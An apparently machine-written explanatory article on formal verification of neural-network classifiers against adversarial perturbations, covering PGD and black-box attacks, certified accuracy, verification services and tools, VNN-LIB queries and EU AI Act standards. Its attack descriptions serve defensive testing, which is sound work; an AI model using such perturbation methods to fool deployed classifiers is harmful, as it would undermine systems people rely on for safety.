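# Formal verification of neural networks against adversarial perturbations as a service during development

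## Adversarial perturbations and what it means to prove a network robust

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. It is most commonly applied to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a network give a wrong answer. An ordinary test runs the network on a finite number of inputs and counts the mistakes, whereas a verifier, the program that attempts the proof, analyzes the whole set at once. Research institutes, software vendors and publicly funded test facilities now offer verification as a service to teams that are still building a model and can retrain it if the result is bad.

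Most of the networks in question are classifiers, which take in a list of numbers (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel in each colour) and return one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. In a feed-forward network, the numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs using learned weights, adds a learned constant to each sum, and usually applies a nonlinear function to the results. The standard choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

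*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. For the input (0.2, 0.3), the first layer produces 0.5 and −0.1, the ReLU turns these into 0.5 and 0, and the last layer produces the scores 1 and 0, so the network picks the first class. An image classifier does the same with thousands or millions of neurons. Every step is arithmetic with known weights, so a claim about the output is a mathematical claim that can in principle be proved.

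### Small changes, wrong answers

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered that a very small change to an image can change the label this arithmetic produces. They used an optimisation procedure to search for such changes to correctly classified images, and found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled a whole column of their altered pictures "ostrich", although each looked the same as its original.

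Random noise does far less harm than adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations computed for that network, about a sixteenth as strong, reduced its accuracy to zero. A team whose network does well on noisy test images has therefore learned little about how it handles adversarial perturbations.

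In the best-known example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted every colour value in a photograph of a panda by the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The network GoogLeNet had recognised the panda in the original but, according to the caption in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), classified the altered picture as a gibbon.

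Goodfellow and colleagues also suggested that such perturbations work because many small changes add up. If a neuron has n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in whichever direction raises the weighted sum increases that sum by εmn. The total effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. An image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 inputs. With ε = 2/255, two brightness steps out of 255, the sum shifts by about 24m, as much as if one input with an average-sized weight had moved by 24 times its full range.

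Researchers have proposed many defences since then, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) still describes the problem as unresolved.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The standard way to look for adversarial perturbations is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the benchmark attack. It works on the loss L, the number that training tries to make small and that is high when the network is wrong. The attack starts at the original input x or at a random point near it, and repeats one step:

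x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss for the correct class y. The attack changes every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then brings any pixel that has changed more than the test allows back within the limit. After a set number of steps, the attack checks the network's prediction, and it usually repeats the process from several other random starting points. Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier method is equivalent to a single step of the maximum allowed size.

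When PGD succeeds, anyone can confirm the result by feeding the altered input to the network and seeing the wrong answer. If it fails, an adversarial input may still exist that the search didn't reach from its starting points. Mądry and colleagues tested how informative such a failure is by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They conceded that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

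PGD can miss adversarial examples. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) computed the exact error of several small MNIST networks under perturbation and compared it with the error PGD had found. For one network, with small perturbations (ε = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1), PGD found an error of 4.11%, and the true figure was 4.38%. For a network of the same design at ε = 0.4, PGD found an error of 39.22%, but the true figure was 48.98%, so the attack had missed about a fifth of the failing images.

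The search misses much more when a network's gradients are misleading. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven appeared strong because their gradients were missing, random or numerically useless. Attacks adapted to this broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

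The pattern has persisted. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a newer defence that kept 61.8% accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack, a widely used package of strong attacks. They computed their own perturbations on a copy of the network, where they replaced the operation that spoiled the gradients with a plain average. Because the defence contained randomness, they also averaged each gradient over many runs. These perturbations reduced accuracy on the original, unmodified network to about 11%.

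Attackers make mistakes too. An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' report contained a bug that allowed perturbations ten times too large, and they now recommend saving every altered image and checking it with a separate program.

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Showing this requires a proof, because no number of failed attacks can rule out a successful one.

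### What a verifier has to prove

A proof needs an exact claim, and the claim begins with the perturbation region, the full set of changed inputs that it covers. The usual region around an input x is

B_ε(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε }

where ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input. Every pixel may move by up to ε, independently of the others. Tjeng and colleagues also require the result to be a valid image, with all values between 0 and 1. Other regions are possible, and choosing one is part of writing the specification.

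The second ingredient is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

margin(x′) = f_y(x′) − max_{i≠y} f_i(x′)

Here f_i(x′) is the score for class i and y is the correct class. In Singh and colleagues' small example the margin is 1 − 0 = 1, if the first class is the correct one. A positive margin means a correct answer. The network is locally robust at x if

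for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, margin(x′) > 0.

Put differently, the smallest margin anywhere in the region must be above zero. Attack and verifier approach this smallest margin from opposite sides. Each input that an attack tries shows that the minimum is at most so much. A verifier computes a value that the minimum cannot fall below, and if that value is positive, the proof is done. (Some papers subtract the other way round. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, take the wrong class's score minus the correct one's, so that robust inputs have a negative value.)

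Testing every perturbed image is infeasible. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may change by up to two brightness steps in either direction, each value has five possible settings, so the region contains up to 5^3072 images, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

A single question put to a verifier is a query. In VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, a query consists of a network, a property and a time limit, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, set out. It can end in three ways:

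- **Proved:** the margin is positive everywhere in the region.
- **Refuted:** the verifier returns a counterexample, a concrete input inside the region for which the network's answer is wrong.
- **Unknown or timed out:** the verifier has found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

The competition gives ten points for a correct verdict of either kind, zero for an unknown, and minus 150 for a wrong verdict. One error therefore cancels fifteen successes, which is fair because the tools' only advantage is certainty. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if it comes with a counterexample they can run.

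A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it settles every query, given enough time; an incomplete verifier may return "unknown" however long it runs. CEA List, a French research institute, describes its verifier PyRAT as sound and, for ReLU networks, also complete.

The time a complete verifier needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues gave theirs up to 20 minutes per image. On two of their MNIST networks, it reached an answer for every test image, taking about ten hours on eight processors for a full test set. On another network, with only 500 ReLUs, it left about 16% of the images undecided. A different, incomplete verifier had already proved the network robust on 372 of those undecided images.

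An "unknown" result is therefore not evidence that the network is fragile. In the same experiments, the best incomplete methods could guarantee robustness only to perturbations less than half as large as those the networks actually withstood. Maleki and Adibi use "false negative" for a robust input that a verifier fails to certify, and they describe such inputs as "verified as non-robust". The phrase is misleading because the verifier has proved these inputs neither robust nor non-robust.

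### Three accuracies for one network

Suppose a team has a test set of 100 inputs and has fixed a perturbation region. The network classifies 90 of the unperturbed inputs correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attack finds counterexamples for 20 of those 90 and fails on the other 70, so the accuracy under attack is 70%. A sound verifier then proves local robustness for 55 of those 70, so the certified accuracy is 55%.

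The team wants to know the true robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which no harmful perturbation exists. The 55 proved inputs count towards it, the 10 misclassified inputs and the 20 with counterexamples do not, and the remaining 15 are undecided, so it lies between 55% and 70%. A stronger attack can lower the upper end, and a better verifier or more computing time can raise the lower end, without any change to the network.

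In practice, the width of the range depends heavily on how the network was trained. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report all three measures for CIFAR-10 networks of identical architecture. They trained some networks to be easy to verify and gave the others only adversarial training, which is training on perturbed inputs found by an attack.

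| Network | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for verification | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Trained for verification | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Adversarial training only | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |

The true robust accuracy of the network in the first row is known to within about three percentage points, while that of the network in the last row could be almost anything up to 72.41%. The "about 0%" comes from a small trial in which the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. The true figure is probably much nearer the top of the range, because Athalye and colleagues found no sign that this kind of adversarial training degrades the gradients that attacks rely on. But that is a judgement about attacks, and almost none of this network's robustness can be proved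 for a customer who needs a guarantee, even though it is the better of the two networks at ε = 2/255 on the other two measures.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate of local robustness covers one network and a specified region around each of one or more inputs. If the team retrains the network, the weights change and the proof no longer applies. If the region allows each pixel to change by at most 2/255, the certificate does not cover an image in which a pixel has changed by 3/255.

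The restriction to particular inputs is the easiest to forget. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, a guidance page for practitioners, stress that the guarantees hold only for small regions around individual points. A certified accuracy of 55% describes only the inputs in the test set. For new pictures from the product's camera, it is a statistical estimate whose reliability depends on how representative the test set is. Developers cannot simply extend the proof to all the pictures the camera will see because, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, that set usually has no precise mathematical definition. Verification uses small regions around known data points instead.

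The verifier also does not check the label. It assumes that the class y given in the data set is correct. If someone labelled a photograph of a wolf as a husky, and the network answers "husky" throughout the region, the verifier will correctly prove the network robust even though its answer is wrong. Stability alone is also easy to achieve. Singh and colleagues note that a classifier which returns the same class for every input is perfectly robust but has very low accuracy. Certified accuracy guards against this by counting only inputs whose proved answer matches the label.

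## How a verification service works with a development team

A team that wants such certificates can hire an institute, buy software and run it itself, or use a commercial platform. RISE, the Research Institutes of Sweden, offers its service through agrifoodTEF, a European test facility for AI in farming and food production. RISE describes its work with a customer step by step.

### One engagement, from first meeting to report

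According to agrifoodTEF's *AI model evaluation and verification*, customers can be companies that develop AI systems or only use them, and the model may be their own, open source or a third party's. A customer might, for example, be building a weeding robot with a neural network that tells crops from weeds. At a first meeting, the company would discuss the options with agrifoodTEF's technical team and experts from RISE, and they would agree on a roadmap. The work may not involve a proof, because RISE's tools range from ordinary performance metrics to formal methods, which it considers most relevant to control systems such as robots and drones, alongside traditional testing.

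RISE and the customer then work out the requirements over several exchanges. The customer might ask that a slight change in light never make the network mistake a seedling for a weed. RISE can suggest further requirements based on the EU's AI Act. They then have to turn each requirement into a specification that a program can check.

Before testing starts, both sides must have any non-disclosure agreement in place, and RISE requires an approved memorandum on the test setup. If the memorandum fixes the perturbation region, the test inputs and the time limit per query, nobody can quietly change them later to improve the result.

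The customer also has to give RISE access to the model's parameters (its learned weights and constants). RISE doesn't generally ask for data sets, but it may need them for particular requirements, such as local robustness, where someone has to supply the inputs to check and their correct labels.

RISE does most of the testing and uses the customer's feedback to refine the requirements. For example, the verifier may find a counterexample that no camera in a field could record, and the customer may then reasonably ask for a narrower region of inputs. But narrowing the region makes the requirement easier to pass, so a careful report would give the results for both the original and the narrower region.

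At the end, RISE gives the customer a written report and presents the results in a review meeting. If the model has failed a requirement, RISE can advise on improving it, including how to retrain it, and then test it again. An engagement can take several weeks, depending on how complex the tests are. RISE can do the work remotely or on site.

The service grew out of a field that was recently at the prototype stage. RISE developed prototype verification tools for use with open-source software in a research project that *Certification of AI models*, also from RISE, lists as completed, with a budget of one million Swedish kronor. It tried the method on case studies, focusing on networks that control a machine, a robot or a manufacturing process. RISE gives no price or past customer results for the agrifoodTEF service, so an outsider cannot tell how often a network passes or how much the retraining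 advice helps.

### Why the service needs the weights

If the customer supplies only a binary or encrypted model, which RISE can run but not read, agrifoodTEF offers only simple tests, because formal verification analyzes the network's arithmetic and so requires access to its weights.

A verifier with access to a network's weights can bound a neuron's output for infinitely many inputs without trying any of them. For example, the first neuron in Singh and colleagues' small network adds two inputs, each with a weight of 1, so inputs of 0.2 and 0.3 produce 0.5. If each input may move by up to 0.1, the output must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. A tester who can only run the network learns the output for each input tried, but nothing certain about the inputs in between.

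Such a tester can still attack the network, and *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems* (Khedher, Awadid and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do so. An attack called ZOO raises one input value slightly, then lowers it slightly, and compares the class scores to estimate the gradient for that value. A full gradient takes two runs per input value, or 6,144 runs for a CIFAR-10 image, so the attack estimates it for only a few randomly chosen values at a time. The Boundary attack needs only the network's final answer. It starts from an image of random pixels and moves it gradually toward the original while keeping the network's answer wrong.

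A counterexample from either attack is as conclusive as one a verifier finds with full access, but the service cannot prove robustness without the weights.

### Institutes, toolboxes and platforms

CEA-List developed its verifier PyRAT because a customer, the energy engineering company Technip Energies, wanted assurance that neural networks would work correctly in critical systems, even with imprecise sensor data or under attack. In *Reliable neural network AIs, guaranteed*, CEA-List explains that it already had Frama-C, a program that analyzes software written in C. It adapted the principle to Python, the language in which developers write most neural networks, and continued to develop PyRAT in partnership with Technip Energies.

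The network detects anomalies on offshore drilling platforms. CEA-List's *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition* also lists work with Renault on a network that inspects images of welds on a production line, and with Airbus on one that helps drones avoid collisions. CEA-List gives no figures for any of the three projects, such as the share of inputs it proved robust or the size of the perturbations. Most of the public evidence for PyRAT comes from benchmarks, including those in the 2024 verification competition, where it placed second.

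CEA-List also states that PyRAT can verify that a network will still recognise road signs in rain or low light. Such a proof would cover only the mathematical description of rain given to the program, and real rain may look different.

A development team that uses a toolbox does the verification itself. MathWorks, which makes the technical computing software MATLAB, sells an AI Verification Library. According to MathWorks' *AI Verification*, the library lets users verify a network's robustness, compute bounds on its outputs and search for adversarial examples. A separate package connects MATLAB to α,β-CROWN, an openly available verifier, and accepts networks in PyTorch and ONNX, two widely used formats.

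MathWorks' worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, shows how to verify the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to steer to avoid a collision. The property to prove is that the network advises "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far enough away. The user supplies a lower and an upper bound for each of five inputs, specifies the required answer, exports the network and calls a single function.

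The check runs in a single call, but preparing it takes expertise. MathWorks sets 17 options, mostly copied from the settings that α,β-CROWN's developers chose for this benchmark. These settings are meant for inputs and outputs on a particular scale, so the user first has to rescale the bounds and the network's first and last layers. If a team rescaled the bounds but not the network, the result would be correct for a different problem from the one they meant to check. MathWorks publishes every step, so anyone with the software can repeat the check.

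Commercial platforms are meant to take over more of this work. Alessio Lomuscio, a professor at Imperial College London, launched the company Safe Intelligence in 2021. In *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, an article for the college, Silverman reports that the company's platform tests a model against whole families of perturbations, such as every change of light that a sunset could create. The platform is also supposed to make models more robust automatically, but the article contains no test results. The intended uses include lending decisions and autonomous cargo aircraft. At the time of its £4.15 million funding round, the company was offering the platform through an early user programme.

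The French company Numalis sells a similar product, Saimple, which customers can run on their own computers or on a hosted service. Numalis says Saimple handles images, time series and tables, while support for language is still in research. Saimple can produce a map of the validation data that shows stable inputs in blue and unstable ones in yellow. However, it overestimates the range of possible outputs, so a yellow point may be an "unknown" rather than a weakness. In another slide, Numalis more accurately labels such a result "not guaranteed".

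### When to check, and when to check again

A network changes many times before release, so verifying it throughout development is harder to arrange than verifying it once at the end. Every retraining voids the earlier certificates, and so does compression, which makes a network smaller or faster, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits.

Even a small change to a network can mean that an earlier robustness proof no longer covers it. Suppose a verifier has proved that the margin is at least 0.05 throughout a region, and compression then shifts each class score by up to 0.03. The correct class could lose 0.03 while a rival gains 0.03, so the margin could fall by 0.06 and become negative. The compressed network may well still be robust, but the old proof doesn't establish that.

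For this reason, MathWorks places verification after compression in its example of a network that estimates how much charge a battery has left. The team defines requirements, prepares data, trains the network, compresses it, and then tests and verifies it. After that, the team builds the network into a larger simulation and generates the code for the device.

The draft third part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) warns that adapting a network to the hardware it will run on may alter its numerical precision and affect its robustness. The draft recommends a statistical check that the network still meets its earlier thresholds. A verifier may not accept the compressed version. In 2024, CEA-List still described support for compressed networks of this kind as future work for PyRAT. In that case, a team can verify the network before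 compression but has to test the final version by other means.

Checks during training are meant to find weaknesses while the team can still correct them. CEA-List's *Countering threats to artificial intelligence systems* recommends running PyRAT at the end of training and again during monitoring, and using the results to retrain the model. Numalis advertises that Saimple can run automatically whenever developers change their software and can compare a model before and after a correction.

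The second part of the robustness series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), sets three conditions for comparing networks by their stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. The networks must perform the same task, and the team must use the same set of inputs and prove the same objective. If a team reduces ε from 8/255 to 2/255 between two rounds, a higher certified accuracy does not show whether the retraining worked.

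Full verification is often too slow to repeat after every training run, since Tjeng and colleagues needed hours even for small networks. The team can instead run an attack and a fast, incomplete verifier on a fixed sample of inputs after each training run, and save full verification for the version it intends to release. If compression or a late correction changes that version, the team can repeat the full verification.

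After release, the certificates remain valid as long as the network stays the same, but its inputs may change. A weeding robot that moves to a region with different soil will capture images unlike those in the original test set. ISO/IEC's draft third part therefore requires regular checks on data that represent current use, more often for riskier applications. If a network keeps learning in operation, the draft requires tests on both the old and the new data.

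### Proof first or attack first?

Khedher and colleagues recommend a three-stage procedure to industrial companies. A company starts with formal evaluation. If the network is too complex or its inputs have too many dimensions for a proof, the company attacks the network instead. If the attacks succeed, it makes the network more robust through adversarial training or other defences.

Later in the same paper, however, they advise companies to start with attacks. They consider it too early to formally evaluate a network that already fails against known attacks, because it needs retraining. Starting with attacks is more practical during development, since finding a successful attack usually takes far less effort than a proof and also settles the query. The first order makes sense as a ranking of evidence, because a company should rely on attacks alone only where it cannot obtain a proof.

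A more serious problem is that the third stage includes gradient masking as a defence. Masking hides the gradients that many attacks use, which creates the false sense of security that Athalye and colleagues exposed. A company that masked the gradients and then repeated the same attacks could get a better result even though its network was no more robust. It is safer to retrain the network with methods that make proofs easier and then try formal evaluation again.

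The size of the network is not the only factor that determines whether a proof is feasible. In *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, Awadid and Robert present the approach of Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy industrial AI. They point out that a model may have no formal specification, that the available tools may not support its type, and that the people who must approve it may not accept formal proofs.

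For these cases, they describe a test by sampling. An engineer applies a perturbation, such as blur, to the test data and measures how far the model's performance drops. If the drop is within the agreed limit, the model passes. If it is slightly too large, the engineer can reduce the perturbation until the model stays within the limit. If it is far too large, the engineer stops and reports the failure. Reducing the perturbation shows how much the model tolerates, but the model has still failed the original requirement.

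Little public evidence exists on how well either procedure works in practice. Khedher and colleagues left the application to real industrial cases for future work and consider the methods for time series not advanced enough. Awadid and Robert report that the programme tried sampling tests on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual industrial control, but they withhold the details because the cases are confidential. SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (June 2026) announced a four-year successor project that may provide more evidence. Its partners, including Safran and Thales, plan to test their methods on about ten industrial cases, focusing on generative AI and on systems that combine neural networks with other techniques.

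### What the law and the standards require

Many providers advertise their services as help with the EU's AI Act. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life cycle. It covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity and calls for measures against them "where appropriate", though machine-learning researchers would call resistance to such inputs robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect the legal terms with the research in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Article 15 doesn't specify a perturbation size or a minimum certified accuracy, and it doesn't mention formal verification.

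The duties for high-risk systems have not yet started to apply. In July 2026, the EU postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that fall under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

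The same regulation moved machinery to Section B of Annex I. For products in that section, most of the Act's high-risk duties, including Article 15, don't apply directly, and lawmakers have to add comparable requirements to the product laws. The duties of a weeding robot's maker may therefore come from the Machinery Regulation.

The new duties generally apply to systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers who regularly retrain a model will have to consider whether an update is such a change.

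European standards are supposed to explain what "appropriate" means in practice. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on robustness and cybersecurity, among other areas, according to its *General FAQ*. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirement. In October 2025, the two bodies decided to speed up the work. They can now skip the final vote on a draft if the consultation of national members goes well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

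The standard on robustness is still at an early stage. According to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet, by July 2026 the committee had published a standard on quality management, but most of the others were still in development. A non-binding guide from the Spanish AI agency AESIA still refers to a draft that combines accuracy and robustness. The committee has since divided the material differently, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start of a separate project on robustness.

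The cybersecurity standard is further along. It entered consultation in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as its publication date. Its scope, which StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* reproduces, includes adversarial examples, again with measures only "where appropriate". A team is also unlikely to find a suitable value for ε in the coming standards. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises the plans for aiming at general coverage and not yet specifying which perturbations, tests and metrics suit each kind of system.

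The international ISO/IEC 24029 series covers proofs in more detail. Its second part, from 2023, describes formal methods in three steps: model the system, define the requirement mathematically, and apply a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The standard is voluntary, but it sets requirements for those who choose to follow it. For example, anyone who uses a stability criterion must define the inputs and outputs it covers and the property they expect. The draft third part offers statistical methods as a complement.

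Neither the AI Act nor any of these standards currently requires a developer to obtain a formal proof of robustness. A proof can be strong evidence for one part of Article 15, but it doesn't establish compliance by itself. Numalis, which helped write the ISO/IEC 24029 series, claims that Saimple ensures compliance with the series and expects the European robustness standard to refer to it. Work on that standard is still at too early a stage to know whether it will.

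### Hiring a service or working in-house

The main reason to hire an outside service is its experience. Verification requires choosing a sensible input region, translating the requirement correctly and finding settings that let the verifier finish. The ACAS Xu example shows how easily a newcomer could get these wrong. An institute has probably seen similar problems before.

Independence is another advantage, since an outsider has less reason to choose a small ε that makes the product look good. This independence is limited when RISE advises a customer on retraining and then tests the new model, because it is partly judging the effect of its own advice. A customer who needs a fully independent verdict could ask one organisation for advice and another for the final test.

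However, the customer has to let outsiders see its weights, which may be among its most valuable assets. A non-disclosure agreement reduces the risk, but a tool that runs on the customer's own computers avoids it. Delay can be an even greater obstacle. A team that trains a new version every few days cannot wait several weeks for a report on each one, and may have replaced the network before its report arrives.

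In-house verification also costs money, including for licences, computing time and staff who understand the results. But once a team has a working setup, it can check the next version with the same specification and settings. Many teams would probably do best to hire an institute for the first round and again before release, and run the intermediate checks themselves. These teams should agree at the first meeting that the institute will hand over its specification files, settings and scripts with the report, because otherwise they would have to rebuild the setup after the next retraining.

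## Turning a robustness requirement into a specification a program can check

A verifier can't check the requirement "a slightly noisy image of a stop sign is still read as a stop sign" until someone decides which images count, how much noise is slight, and what "read as" means for a network that returns scores. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, describe the workflow that recent standards recommend for control systems. A safety engineer derives the requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer makes it concrete, and a formal methods expert encodes it for the tool. These specialists use different technical languages and often misunderstand each other, so they may need several rounds to get the specification right.

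### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose the network sorts 30 × 30 pixel images of German traffic signs into 43 classes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a network with this format among the competition's benchmarks. Each pixel has three colour values, so the input consists of 2,700 numbers.

The team first chooses the test inputs, for example 100 labelled photographs of stop signs. It then chooses a way to measure how far a changed image is from the original, and a limit ε on that distance. Finally, it states what the network must do. With the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value, and ε = 8/255, the requirement for one photograph x becomes:

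for every valid image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255, f_stop(x′) > f_j(x′) for each of the other 42 classes j.

The output condition should name the correct class. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) gives a common alternative, f(x) = f(x′), which requires only that the answer stay the same. A network could meet this condition by giving the same wrong answer throughout the region.

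### Distances and the choice of ε

An image file usually stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and developers often rescale these values to lie between 0 and 1. On the rescaled range, ε = 8/255 is about 3% of the full range and lets a stored value of 120 become anything from 112 to 128. If the network expects numbers from 0 to 255, the same region has ε = 8. Entering 8/255 for that network by mistake would make the region so small that a proof would be almost useless.

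The ℓ2 distance limits the combined change instead:

‖x′ − x‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

If every value in the traffic-sign image changes by 8/255, the ℓ2 distance is √2700 × 8/255, or about 1.63. An ℓ2 limit of that size allows this change, but it also allows two values to go from 0 to 1 while the rest stay the same, because that distance is only √2, or about 1.41. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 rules out the second change. It is also easier to encode, because it needs only a lower and an upper bound for each input, whereas the ℓ2 limit needs a quadratic constraint.

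A team can base ε on measurements of the camera's noise. Suppose the noise in each of the 2,700 values is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of three brightness steps. On average, about 20 values will then be off by more than eight steps, so a proof for ε = 8/255 would miss almost every noisy image, even though it would cover many patterns this camera will never produce. With ε = 15/255, only about one noisy image in 650 lies outside the region, but the larger region is harder to verify and more likely to contain a real counterexample.

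The traffic-sign benchmark tests each image at ε = 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably measured in brightness steps, rather than at a single value. With three images for each of three networks, this makes 45 queries, which is enough to compare verifiers. Three images are far too few to estimate a network's certified accuracy.

### Writing the query as a search for a counterexample

A query describes a counterexample, which is an input that violates the requirement. For the stop sign, this is an image in the region for which some other class scores at least as high as "stop sign".

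The query consists of two files. The first contains the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which describes a network as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplications and ReLUs, and the data that flow between them. The second contains the property in VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the files are separate so that a verifier can work on the same model file that the developers deploy.

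For the two-input network of Singh and colleagues, with the original input (0.2, 0.3), ε = 0.1 and the first class as the correct one, a query in the new version of VNN-LIB looks like this, after a line with the version number:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.1))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.3))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.4))
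(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

Numbering starts at zero, so X[0] is the first input. The first four assertions define the region, and the fifth describes a failure, in which the second class scores at least as high as the first. A counterexample must satisfy all five.

The stop-sign query has the same structure but needs 5,400 input bounds, followed by 42 comparisons joined by "or". Developers generate such files with a script, and a small mistake in the script can make a network pass when it should fail. If the script joins the comparisons with "and", a counterexample must make all 42 other classes score at least as high as "stop sign". The verifier could then correctly report that no such image exists, even though the network mistakes some images for a speed limit. A team can catch this mistake by running the query on a network known to fail. If a lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the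 region is empty and every network passes. A team can catch this by checking that the original image satisfies the input bounds.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, and developers of different verifiers implemented incompatible variants. Version 1.0 also allowed only one network with one input and one output. On 14 December 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a version with a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of what each query means. Users can now refer to several networks, several inputs and outputs, and values inside a network's hidden layers. The release also standardised the commands for calling a verifier.

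Support for several networks is especially useful during development. A team can declare the original network and a compressed one with the same structure, and check whether their outputs ever differ by more than a set amount. It can also declare the same network twice to compare its outputs for two inputs.

Users must now also state the type of number. In the example above, "real" lets the verifier treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although a computer rounds the results when it runs the network.

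Adoption has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 benchmarks in the 2026 competition's regular track came with a version 2.0 specification. The verifiers could handle most of these specifications and used the version 1.0 files for the rest. The organisers want to drop version 1.0 next year.

### Brightness, blur, rotation and camera movement

Many ordinary changes alter an image's pixels substantially but in a regular way. Suppose dusk lowers every colour value by 50 steps. A pixel-wise region that includes this change needs ε = 50/255, but it also includes images in which neighbouring pixels move 50 steps in opposite directions, which could hide the lettering on the sign. The network might fail on such an image and still work correctly at dusk.

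It is better to describe the darkening by a single number b, which the team subtracts from every value:

x′ᵢ = max(0, xᵢ − b), with 0 ≤ b ≤ 50/255

This is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, so the team can add it to the front of the network as an extra layer. The combined network has one input, b, so the verifier checks one interval instead of 2,700.

Blur can be handled in the same way. If x is the sharp photograph and blur(x) is the fully blurred one, then (1 − t)·x + t·blur(x) moves from the first to the second as t goes from 0 to 1. Pixels in an evenly coloured area hardly change, while those at the edge of a letter may change a great deal, so a region that lets every pixel vary by up to the same ε describes blur badly.

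Rotation also depends on one number, the angle, but pixel values don't change linearly with it. Rotating a 30-pixel-wide image by 4° moves a point at the edge by about one pixel. Where white lettering meets a red background, that shift can change a pixel from one colour to the other.

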